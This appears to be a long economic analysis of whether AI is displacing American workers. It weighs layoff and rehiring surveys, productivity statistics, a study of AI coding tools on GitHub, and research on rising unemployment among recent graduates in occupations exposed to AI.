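In the December 2025 Harvard Business Review survey, about 60% of executives reported cuts made in anticipation of AI, which suggests that such cuts are common. Another question found that 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use. These figures do not show that anticipatory cuts outnumber displacement by 30 to one, because only the 60% includes small cuts.

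The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found far fewer AI layoffs when it surveyed businesses in its region in 2026. TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended* reported that 4% of service firms using AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months. No manufacturers reported AI layoffs in 2025 or 2026. The bank does not sell AI products or recruitment services, so its survey is more trustworthy than most on this subject.

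Both surveys can be accurate. Harvard Business Review asked executives from around the world, perhaps mostly at large companies, whereas a regional survey reaches many small ones. An executive may also count a job as "cut" when the company has only left it empty. In the New York survey, 15% of service firms said AI had led them to hire fewer people, nearly four times the share that reported layoffs, and 13% said AI had led them to hire more. These are shares of firms, not jobs, so a few large employers could still have cut more jobs than all the small ones added.

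TechRadar's suggestion that AI layoffs may have ended goes too far. In the New York Fed's 2025 survey, 1% of service firms reported AI layoffs over the previous six months, so the share had since risen. But 13% expected to make such layoffs in the following six months. The periods don't match exactly, but far fewer firms seem to have made AI layoffs than expected to.

### How often do companies rehire?

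Robert Half, a staffing firm, surveyed American hiring managers who had cut a job because of AI. Nearly a third of them, and 44% of those in finance, had since hired someone for the same or a similar job, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026). Robert Half earns money when companies recruit, so it benefits if employers believe AI can't replace people.

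The result is a share of managers, not of jobs. If 100 managers each cut ten jobs and 32 of them later refilled one, 32% of managers would have rehired but only 3.2% of the jobs would have come back. Managers also refill some jobs they cut for reasons unrelated to AI, so without a comparison group the survey can't show that AI cuts fail unusually often. The same applies to Forrester's finding that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, because some employers regret ordinary layoffs too.

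Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a clearer example of a mistaken forecast. International Business Times UK lists it among the companies that reversed course. In 2025 the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service workers because a new voice bot was reducing calls. The workers' union said calls were rising and the bank was asking staff to work overtime. In August the bank admitted that it still needed the jobs and let the workers keep them.

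## Whether productivity shows AI replacing workers

US productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it. But the improvement began before many companies used generative AI, and growth was no faster in 2026 than in 2025. This is good evidence that AI has not replaced millions of American workers, but it hardly helps show whether AI has replaced tens of thousands, because the effect on productivity would be smaller than the usual errors in the data.

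### How the test works

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so for small changes:

productivity growth = output growth − growth in hours worked

If output rises by 3% in a year and hours by 1%, productivity rises by about 2%. Suppose an insurer's 100 claims clerks work 4,000 hours a week and settle 8,000 claims, or two an hour. If software lets 50 clerks settle the same 8,000 claims in 2,000 hours, productivity doubles to four claims an hour. When many companies replace workers and still produce as much as before, national productivity has to rise.

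Productivity rises even if the other 50 clerks quickly find new jobs. Total hours then return to their old level, but the country has the insurer's output plus whatever the clerks produce elsewhere. The gain is smaller if they move to less productive work. Economists can therefore use productivity to look for signs that AI is replacing workers even when unemployment is low.

A single round of replacing workers with AI raises productivity growth only once. For productivity to keep growing one percentage point faster, companies would have to replace another 1% of the workforce every year.

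However, strong productivity growth doesn't prove that AI is replacing workers. The January edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) lists technology, capital investment, the use of spare capacity, management and workers' effort among the many influences on productivity. Average productivity can also rise because the mix of work changes. If a restaurant closes and a software company carries on as before, average output per hour goes up even though nobody is working faster.

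### How many workers AI would have to replace

American employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls. The table shows how much replacing some of them with AI would add to a year's productivity growth if output stayed the same and the replaced workers had average productivity.

| Workers replaced in a year | Added productivity growth |
|---|---|
| 54,694 (AI-attributed cuts, January to November 2025) | 0.03 percentage points |
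| 142,393 (AI-attributed cuts, January to November 2026) | 0.09 points |
| 480,000 | 0.3 points |
| 1.6 million | 1 point |

The effect on the official figure would be slightly larger, because BLS's main measure leaves out farms, government and non-profits.

Even if AI had replaced every worker in the 2025 count, the effect would be too small to detect in the productivity data. BLS first estimated productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%, then revised it to 2.4%. Replacing 480,000 people would change the growth rate by as much as that ordinary revision did.

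Replacement on the scale some forecasters expect would be much easier to see. Goldman Sachs thinks AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. If that happened over ten years and output didn't fall, productivity would grow almost one percentage point faster each year. A few years of data should reveal a change that large, unless something else was holding productivity down.

### What Oxford Economics saw

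According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the brief found that productivity growth had been "weak and volatile" in the US, Japan, the eurozone and the UK since the release of generative AI. Oxford Economics attributed an earlier burst of US productivity growth to hoarded labour and thought the slowdown that followed was cyclical. According to Lichtenberg, the firm concluded that companies were still experimenting with AI.

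Capital Economics, another forecasting firm, applied the same test to output per worker between early 2022 and mid-2025. It found that productivity was flat or falling in most rich countries, "with the important exception of the US". This exception weakens the international comparison for the country most important to Oxford Economics' argument, because weak productivity in Japan or Germany is poor evidence about why American companies are laying people off.

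In September 2026 Capital Economics attributed a recent revival in British productivity to weaker growth in hours worked, not to faster economic growth or a widespread boost from AI. But if AI were replacing workers, hours would also grow more slowly while output held steady. To tell whether AI replaced workers in Britain, economists need to know which industries cut hours and whether those industries were using AI.

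The brief came out one day too early to include the American productivity figures for the third quarter of 2025, which BLS published on 8 January after a delay caused by a government shutdown. Productivity had grown at an annual rate of 4.9%, meaning it would rise 4.9% if that quarter's pace lasted a year. BLS also raised its estimate for the second quarter from 3.3% to 4.1%.

Lichtenberg reported that the brief described recent productivity growth as slowing. That was a fair reading of the data available on 7 January, since productivity had grown 2.8% in 2024 but only 1.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2025. The new figures raised the annual rate to 1.9%, still below the 2024 rate.

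Later revisions to the data gave the brief less support. In mid-2026, BLS estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Its estimate of output growth was much the same as in the January release, but its estimate of hours worked was lower.

### What happened to productivity in 2026

The table combines BLS's quarterly figures into growth over whole years because single quarters are a poor guide. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026 and 4.9% in the third, and BLS cut its estimate for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.6%. Each row runs from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next, except the last, which covers the year to the third quarter of 2026 and uses newer estimates than the others.

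| Year | Productivity | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −1.4% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 3.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| 2024 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 2025 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| To the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

Productivity grew fastest in 2023, when companies were only starting to try out generative AI. Hours worked nearly stopped growing that year and have grown at the same low rate since. If AI had been replacing many more people each year, output should have grown faster or hours should have started to fall. Neither happened, although AI systems improved enormously between 2023 and 2026 and employers blamed AI for far more job cuts.

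Productivity growth in 2023 was partly a rebound from 2022. Employers increased hours much faster than output during the hiring boom, so output per hour fell, and it recovered when they stopped hiring. Indeed Hiring Lab still described the growth of early 2026 as a continuing reversal of that slump. But this explanation gets weaker with time. Growth might have been expected to return to its slow pace of the 2010s once productivity had recovered, yet it has stayed well above that pace for nearly three years.

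The newest figures, in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (December 2026), raised the estimate of annualized productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest rate in six years. Output grew by 4.9% and hours did not change. The annual rate rose from 2.1%, the estimate in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%.

Some of that quarter's jump may not last. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton found that the big change from the previous quarter was in inventories, the goods companies had made but not sold. These count as output when companies make them. If businesses run down their inventories in the next few quarters, production will grow more slowly than sales, and productivity growth will probably slow too.

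Over a longer period, productivity growth has clearly improved, from 1.5% a year between late 2007 and late 2019 to 2.3% a year since then. The extra 0.8 percentage points a year are equal to the work of about 1.3 million people, so AI could have replaced many workers if it produced most of the extra growth. But the recent growth rate is close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

The best evidence of a recent acceleration comes from American corporations outside finance, which produce about half of the country's output. Their productivity rose by 5.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with a first estimate of 2.8% for the year before. But BLS calculates their output from their costs and incomes, including profits, and often revises it heavily. In January 2026 it cut its estimate of their productivity growth for 2024 from 4.3% to 2.6%. Manufacturing productivity, by contrast,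 fell by 0.1% over the year.

### Is AI behind the faster growth?

Most economists who have examined the national figures doubt that AI started the acceleration in productivity. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, dates it to mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. The timing better matches the period when Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often as the pandemic eased. Syverson thinks AI may have begun to contribute since then, and that it becomes a more plausible cause the longer the fast growth lasts.

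Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, similarly judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far and thought the recent pickup probably had older causes. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the pickup to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring after the pandemic.

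Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, makes the best-known case that AI is raising productivity. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. Brynjolfsson argued that the US was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but added that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend. The Decoder noted that he had co-founded an AI consulting firm.

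Productivity growth has continued since then but has not sped up, so it only partly supports Brynjolfsson's view. In February, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

Industry figures are a better test than national ones, because any productivity gains from AI should be largest in the industries that use it most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts American industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. If AI were the cause, the gap in growth rates should have been widening, but each group had kept to a fairly steady trend.

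Syverson compared the change in each industry's contribution to productivity growth after 2019 with the share of its companies using AI in 2025. Industries that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large improvement and little AI use. Without retail the relationship is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping an industry from so small a sample because it doesn't fit the pattern.

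The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, also found signs that AI raises productivity. But the results in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* were less robust when the bureau's economists changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

The most striking rise in productivity is in the information industry, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The industry's productivity has grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so only about six percentage points of the increase are unusual.

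The information industry employs 1.8% of American workers, or roughly 2.9 million people. An extra 6% of output per worker equals the work of about 170,000 of them, but AI didn't necessarily replace that many people. The industry includes data centres, and a company that fills one with new servers can sell far more computing power with hardly any more staff. Productivity in the industry could therefore rise sharply because other companies are buying AI, even if nobody in the industry has lost a job to it.

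Stephen Brown of Capital Economics nevertheless thought AI was having an effect in information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He accepted that over-hiring during the pandemic explained earlier job cuts, but thought it could not explain continued cuts during a boom. His argument also fits the technology layoffs of 2026, though it applies to only a small part of the workforce.

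Evidence from other office industries is less clear. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, found that output in finance, insurance, information and professional services kept rising after employment there peaked in November 2022 (reported by Ma). OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, too late to have caused the peak. AI could have helped these companies avoid hiring afterwards, and Levanon calls it a "plausible contributor" whose effect the data cannot isolate.

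Even if AI is raising productivity, it may not be reducing employment. A company's productivity can rise by 10% because fewer people produce the same amount or because the same people produce 10% more. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the company may still need all its staff. Syverson notes that, for this reason, employment would not fall by half if productivity doubled.

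Within five weeks of the brief, Oxford Economics was itself forecasting strong productivity growth in the US. In February, Michael Pearce forecast that the economy would grow 2.8% with few new jobs. Those jobs would raise employment by at most 0.3%, so output per worker would rise by about 2.5%.

Pearce's forecast did not contradict the brief, which had covered four economies and said only that productivity was "generally" not accelerating. Pearce also credited the improvement mainly to causes other than AI. But the forecast made the firm's argument harder to prove for the US. In January the firm could treat weak productivity as evidence that AI was not replacing workers. Now it had to argue that the growth had other causes.

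### Why time saved on tasks may not add up

Many experiments have found that AI helps people work faster. Such gains can be real and still have little effect on a company's output.

Suppose a claims clerk spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week writing letters, and AI halves that. The clerk saves 4 hours, or 10% of the week. The insurer gains only if the clerk uses the time to settle more claims, or if it cuts the clerk's hours. If every claim has to wait for an engineer to inspect the damage, writing letters faster won't help the insurer settle more claims.

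The insurer could get more out of AI by letting customers send photographs, so that the engineer visits only the difficult cases. This would require new rules, training and perhaps new software, which is why Oxford Economics expected change to come slowly.

Computers followed this pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle that economists call the Solow paradox. But between 1995 and 2004 American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year, about twice the rate of the 2010s. So a small effect from AI today is weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

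Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock offer an explanation called the productivity J-curve. Companies that adopt a major new technology first have to train staff, redesign procedures and reorganise. This work is an investment in future output, but accountants usually record it only as a cost. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, or grows more slowly than actual productivity. Later it grows faster than actual productivity, because the earlier work raises output but statisticians do not count it as an input. On a chart, the dip followed by a rise looks like a J.

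Because of the J-curve, AI could replace some workers before measured productivity rises. Suppose the insurer replaces 50 of its clerks with software and hires 50 people to retrain staff and redesign its procedures. It still settles 8,000 claims in 4,000 hours of work, so its measured productivity stays the same. When the redesign is finished and the 50 new people leave, measured productivity doubles.

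Mass replacement would be much harder to hide in this way. To hide the loss of 1.6 million jobs, companies would need about 1.6 million other people doing work that the statistics miss. If employers dismissed workers and produced as much as before, hours would fall and productivity would rise. The J-curve is therefore a better reason to expect larger effects later than to think AI has already replaced millions of people unnoticed.

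The theory is also hard to prove wrong, because an economist can attribute weak growth to the investment phase and strong growth to the harvest phase. Syverson and colleagues found that the investment phase for earlier technologies could last well over a decade, so several more years of slow growth would not refute the theory.

Statisticians can also miss productivity gains because they often infer the output of services from revenue. If a translation agency uses AI to translate twice as many pages and halves its price per page, its revenue stays the same, and the official figures will show no increase in output unless statisticians notice the fall in price.

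### More code, but not as much more software

Software development is the best place to observe bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and websites record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when the tools were less widespread.

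The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents carry out a whole task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
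| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) but released only 30% more software. Counting lines of code would exaggerate the gain even more, partly because AI can produce code that nobody uses.

The authors think people slow down the later stages because somebody still has to review the code, decide whether to accept it and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work AI speeds up and the human work that follows. This measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra reviewing, and at high values it could almost replace reviewing.

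A simplified version of their model has one stage of coding and one of human review, which matter equally:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying code by 2.8 while review stays the same raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by no more than 26%, because review would still limit output. To get past that limit, AI has to take over some of the reviewing or make it faster.

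Productivity may be starting to show AI replacing workers. Autocomplete alone increased releases by 10%, a third of the gain from all three tools together. The study's data end in the first half of 2026, and AI has improved since then, so the gain may already be larger.

The researchers also looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps grew in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or users may need time to discover them.

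The developers chose when to adopt AI, so they may have adopted it when they were about to do more work anyway. The researchers found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption, and tools without AI did not produce the same effect. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where a smaller increase in releases could still save a lot of money.

If employers don't want more software, even a 30% gain could lead them to lay off many developers. A company with 100 developers could produce as many releases as before with about 77. A manager who judged by commits instead would think 36 were enough and would dismiss 41 people the company still needed.

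## Why graduate unemployment rose

Recent graduates make up only about 5% of the American labour force, so AI could replace many of their first jobs without visibly affecting national productivity. Oxford Economics thought weak job markets and a growing supply of graduates explained their rising unemployment better than AI did, and low hiring probably explains much of it. But graduate unemployment rose again in early 2026 while the overall rate barely changed, and payroll records and online résumés show employers hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. Economists still disagree about how much of that AI caused.

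### The brief's case

Unemployment among recent US graduates rose from about 3.9% in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 5.5% in March 2025, then fell to about 4.9% by August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Oxford Economics argued that the rate should not have fallen if the effect of AI were growing steadily. It also thought that a net rise of one percentage point in almost three years was unremarkable, and that unemployment among other graduates had followed a similar path.

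In past American slowdowns, graduate unemployment rose more sharply than overall unemployment, partly because companies usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

Neil Shearing, chief economist at Capital Economics, pointed out in *AI and the macro outlook* (2025) that the unemployment rate among recent graduates overtook the rate for all workers in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

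Comparing young graduates with young workers without degrees gives the brief less support. Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025) reports that unemployment was more than eight percentage points higher among those without degrees after the 2008 financial crisis, and again in 2020. In April 2025 the gap was about 1.6 points. It widened in the earlier slumps because they hit building sites and restaurants hardest. The narrow gap in 2025 suggests that something was hurting office jobs in particular, which could be AI or the end of the hiring boom in technology.

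Part of the narrowing in the unemployment gap between graduates and non-graduates may only reflect young people without degrees leaving the labour force. Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, found that the share of young people without degrees who were working or looking for work fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2025, compared with 0.8 points among young graduates.

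### Comparing countries

Oxford Economics also compared how graduate unemployment changed in several countries between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025. It rose most in countries where overall unemployment had risen most, such as Canada and the US, and much less in Japan and South Korea, where employers were still short of workers. If AI were the main cause, graduates should also have struggled in countries with plenty of vacancies, at least where companies were using AI.

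Shearing found a similar pattern among young people in general. Youth unemployment rose most in Canada and parts of Europe, including France, between January 2022 and June 2025. Shearing noted that these economies had not led the AI boom.

This is reasonable evidence that weak job markets hurt graduates everywhere, but weaker evidence about AI in the US, because the countries differ in many other ways. Japan's workforce is ageing, for example, so its employers may want graduates even if software can do some of their work. A weak economy could also explain most of the rise in Canada but only part of it in the US.

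### More graduates and fewer vacancies

A small change in the number of graduates or jobs can greatly change the unemployment rate. Suppose 1,000 recent graduates want to work and employers have jobs for 960 of them.

| | Graduates who want work | Jobs for them | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 2% more graduates | 1,020 | 960 | 60 | 5.9% |
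| 2% fewer jobs | 1,000 | 940 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Both | 1,020 | 940 | 80 | 7.8% |

The example assumes that the number of jobs does not depend on the number of graduates. In practice, employers may create more graduate jobs when there are many applicants, and some graduates will take jobs that don't need a degree. Both would hold unemployment down.

The share of Americans aged 22 to 27 with a university education has risen from 32% to 35% since 2019. In the eurozone, the share of people aged 25 to 29 with a university education rose from 39% in 2019 to 45% in 2024. If these age groups stayed the same size, the number of graduates grew by about 1.5% a year in the US and 2.9% a year in the eurozone.

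The supply argument is therefore about half as strong for the US, and Oxford Economics wrote that extra graduates had contributed to the rise "particularly in the Eurozone". Supply also can't explain why the US had one of the largest rises in graduate unemployment when its supply of graduates was growing more slowly. By November 2022, the number of American graduates had been growing for three years, but their unemployment rate was still only 3.9%. Employers must have been absorbing the extra graduates until then, so weaker hiring has to be part of the explanation for the later rise in unemployment.

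The supply of graduates also depends on how many look for work. *Class of 2026*, a series of posts from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, reports that a growing share of young graduates were looking for jobs and that employment had not kept up.

### Graduate unemployment in 2026

The fall in graduate unemployment that Oxford Economics cited did not last. The New York Fed, the standard source for this data, put recent graduates' unemployment rate at about 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026, slightly above the March 2025 peak. Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years* gives 5.6% for the same quarter and 4.2% for all workers. The table's earlier figures for all workers are the official national rates.

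| | Recent graduates | All workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 0.3 points |
| March 2025 | 5.5% | 4.2% | 1.3 points |
| August 2025 | 4.9% | 4.3% | 0.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7% | 4.2% | 1.5 points |

From November 2022 to August 2025, when the brief's data ended, the graduate unemployment rate rose about 1.4 times as much as the overall rate, which fits the brief's description of an ordinary slowdown. By early 2026 it had risen three times as much, which fits that description less well.

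However, the fall in 2025 and the later rise are both uncertain because the figures come from a household survey that reaches few recent graduates. If it covers about 3,000 of them in the labour force each month, an unemployment rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Averaging several months reduces the error, but a change of 0.6 or 0.8 points could still be partly chance.

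Low hiring and few layoffs together can explain why graduates did worse while overall unemployment held steady. Entrepreneur quoted Lawrence Katz, a labour economist at Harvard, as saying that "the overall labor market is not in a recession right now" but that it felt like one for young graduates.

The Economic Policy Institute found that hiring had weakened across industries, not just in those that employ many young graduates, and argued that this suggested AI was not the cause. It added that the information industry, which has been losing jobs and may be especially exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. But a worker's industry is a poor guide to whether AI can do their work, because banks, hospitals and manufacturers all employ programmers and customer service staff.

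The unemployment rate also doesn't show how many graduates settle for jobs that don't usually require a degree. In early 2026, 41.5% of employed recent graduates held such jobs, a slightly smaller share than before, according to the New York Fed. At least in that quarter, graduates did not seem to be avoiding unemployment by taking lower-level jobs in greater numbers.

By October, Goldman Sachs economists thought AI was weakening hiring, especially of younger workers, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026).

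### What Oxford Economics said in May 2025

Eight months before the brief, Oxford Economics had given AI a larger role in graduate unemployment. The summary of its *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025) attributes graduate unemployment to "structural shifts in tech hiring and the growing impact of AI". The firm thought the main cause was a lasting change in how technology companies hired, while the supply of workers was growing strongly. It attributed some of the rise to hiring returning to normal after the pandemic, and saw signs that AI was displacing entry-level jobs at higher rates.

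Matthew Martin, who wrote the report, told Axios that it was "some of the first evidence" supporting the fear that AI was eliminating entry-level office jobs. He thought many of these jobs were probably disappearing because AI made senior workers more productive. According to CBS News, Oxford Economics calculated that recent graduates accounted for 12% of the rise in national unemployment since mid-2023, more than twice their share of the labour force.

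Oxford Economics attributed part of the rise to the supply of graduates in both publications, but its explanation for the rest changed. In May 2025 it emphasised a structural change in technology hiring, to which AI contributed. In January 2026 it emphasised cyclical weakness across the job market and treated AI as the less likely explanation.

The firm had some reason to change its mind, since graduate unemployment had fallen after the May report. Its global team also wrote the January brief and compared several countries, while Martin studied only the US. But the structural change in technology hiring that Martin described can't have disappeared in eight months, and the later rise in graduate unemployment makes the May report look more convincing than it did in January.

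The numbers in the two publications are not directly comparable. Martin's report put unemployment at close to 6% in April 2025 for people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree. Poleg explains in *Graduate unemployment* that the New York Fed also includes people with higher degrees and leaves out anyone still studying.

### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

Payroll records provide some of the best evidence that something besides a weak economy is hurting young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use data from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which they first published in August 2025 and have since extended to June 2026. They follow the same firms from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

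Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, rather than 89. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

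The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI. Young people already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. A count of announced job cuts would not include the fall in hiring.

A growing supply of graduates can't explain the fall by itself. If more graduates were competing for the same kinds of work, employers should have filled at least as many of those jobs as before, perhaps at lower pay. Instead, they employed fewer young people in those jobs, and base pay followed a similar path in exposed and less exposed jobs.

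Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people, but showed no similar fall where it mostly helps people do them. They classified the occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude.

The 19% does not measure how many people AI put out of work. The exposed occupations employed 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample, so if employment in those occupations had grown as fast as in the others, total employment in this age group would have been higher by about 12% of its starting level. But graduate unemployment rose by less than two percentage points. Most of the shortfall must therefore reflect young people who found jobs elsewhere or stayed out of the labour force, or a gap that exists in the sample but not in the economy as a whole.

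National survey data support the last possibility. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13% in the ADP sample but 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2% could be due to chance. The two sources showed similar gaps for professional services, information and finance, at 23% and 21%. They differed mainly in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew much faster in exposed occupations in the government survey. Part of the difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

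### Comparisons within the same firm

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations within the same firm, to check whether young people in exposed jobs simply worked for firms that had a bad few years. If a struggling bank hires a fifth fewer young people for every kind of job, there is no gap between its occupations. If it hires fewer young analysts but as many young maintenance workers as before, the bank's overall troubles can't explain the difference.

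The first version of the study relied heavily on this comparison, but the results have become less stable. The table shows the estimated change in employment for 22- to 25-year-olds relative to the least exposed jobs in the same firms.

| Data and sample | Most exposed fifth of occupations | Next most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | −11% | −10% |
| 2026 version, same rules for including firms | −5% | −12% |
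| 2026 version, looser rules | −7% | −11% |

The 5% fall could easily be due to chance. The other estimates are statistically significant, but in the new data the most exposed jobs did better than the next most exposed, whereas a simple AI explanation predicts they would do worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise the new version in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), where they accept that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

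The latest version emphasises the simpler 19% comparison, which does not adjust for differences between firms. The 13% and 16% in earlier versions came from the within-firm method, so the three figures do not form one series.

### Did the gap start too early?

Critics have objected that jobs exposed to AI were already declining before ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It then fell by about 30 points.

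They reply that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom. By November 2022, exposed jobs were back at their 2018 and 2019 level. A simple return to normal should have stopped there, but exposed jobs fell another 17 points.

This is a good answer to the claim that the whole decline was a correction. But the pace of the decline hardly changed. The gap moved by about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022, and by about 0.4 from then until June 2026. If AI replaced the correction as the cause at the end of 2022, it coincidentally produced almost the same rate of decline. The gap also has not widened faster as AI has improved.

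### Did higher interest rates cause it?

Interest rates began to rise eight months before ChatGPT came out. In a 2026 working paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet proposed higher rates as an alternative explanation for the trouble in jobs exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be jobs AI can't do. When they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI stays at 18%. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

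As they acknowledge, their measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss the damage that higher rates did to software companies that depended on cheap finance. However, the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

### Did remote work cause it?

Many of the jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, economists at the London School of Economics, argue that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. New employees learn more slowly when they rarely see their colleagues, and training them takes more of senior staff's time, so companies have less reason to hire them.

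Serôdio describes Lambert and Schindler's results in *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*. Junior workers' share of new hires has fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019 in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The share fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, and also in those better suited to remote work. But when Lambert and Schindler considered both factors at once, the effect of AI almost vanished. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP data and found the reverse.

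| Change in juniors' share of new hires by 2025, in percentage points | Online profiles (Lambert and Schindler) | ADP payrolls (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure alone | −1.4 to −1.9 | −1.1 |
| AI exposure, allowing for remote work | −0.4 to +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Remote work alone | −1.4 to −1.9 | −0.3 |
| Remote work, allowing for AI exposure | about the same as alone | +0.6 |

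Each figure is for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average. The studies cover different employers and define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler used a seniority rating for each job, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age. Neither result settles the question until someone finds out which of these differences matters.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. In these jobs too, young people's employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, which is harder to attribute to remote work.

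### Does the result depend on how researchers measure exposure?

Researchers have to estimate how much of a job AI can do, so the findings could depend on the ratings they use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, including one based on what people ask Microsoft's Copilot to do. On all five, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed. This result does not seem to depend on the choice of rating.

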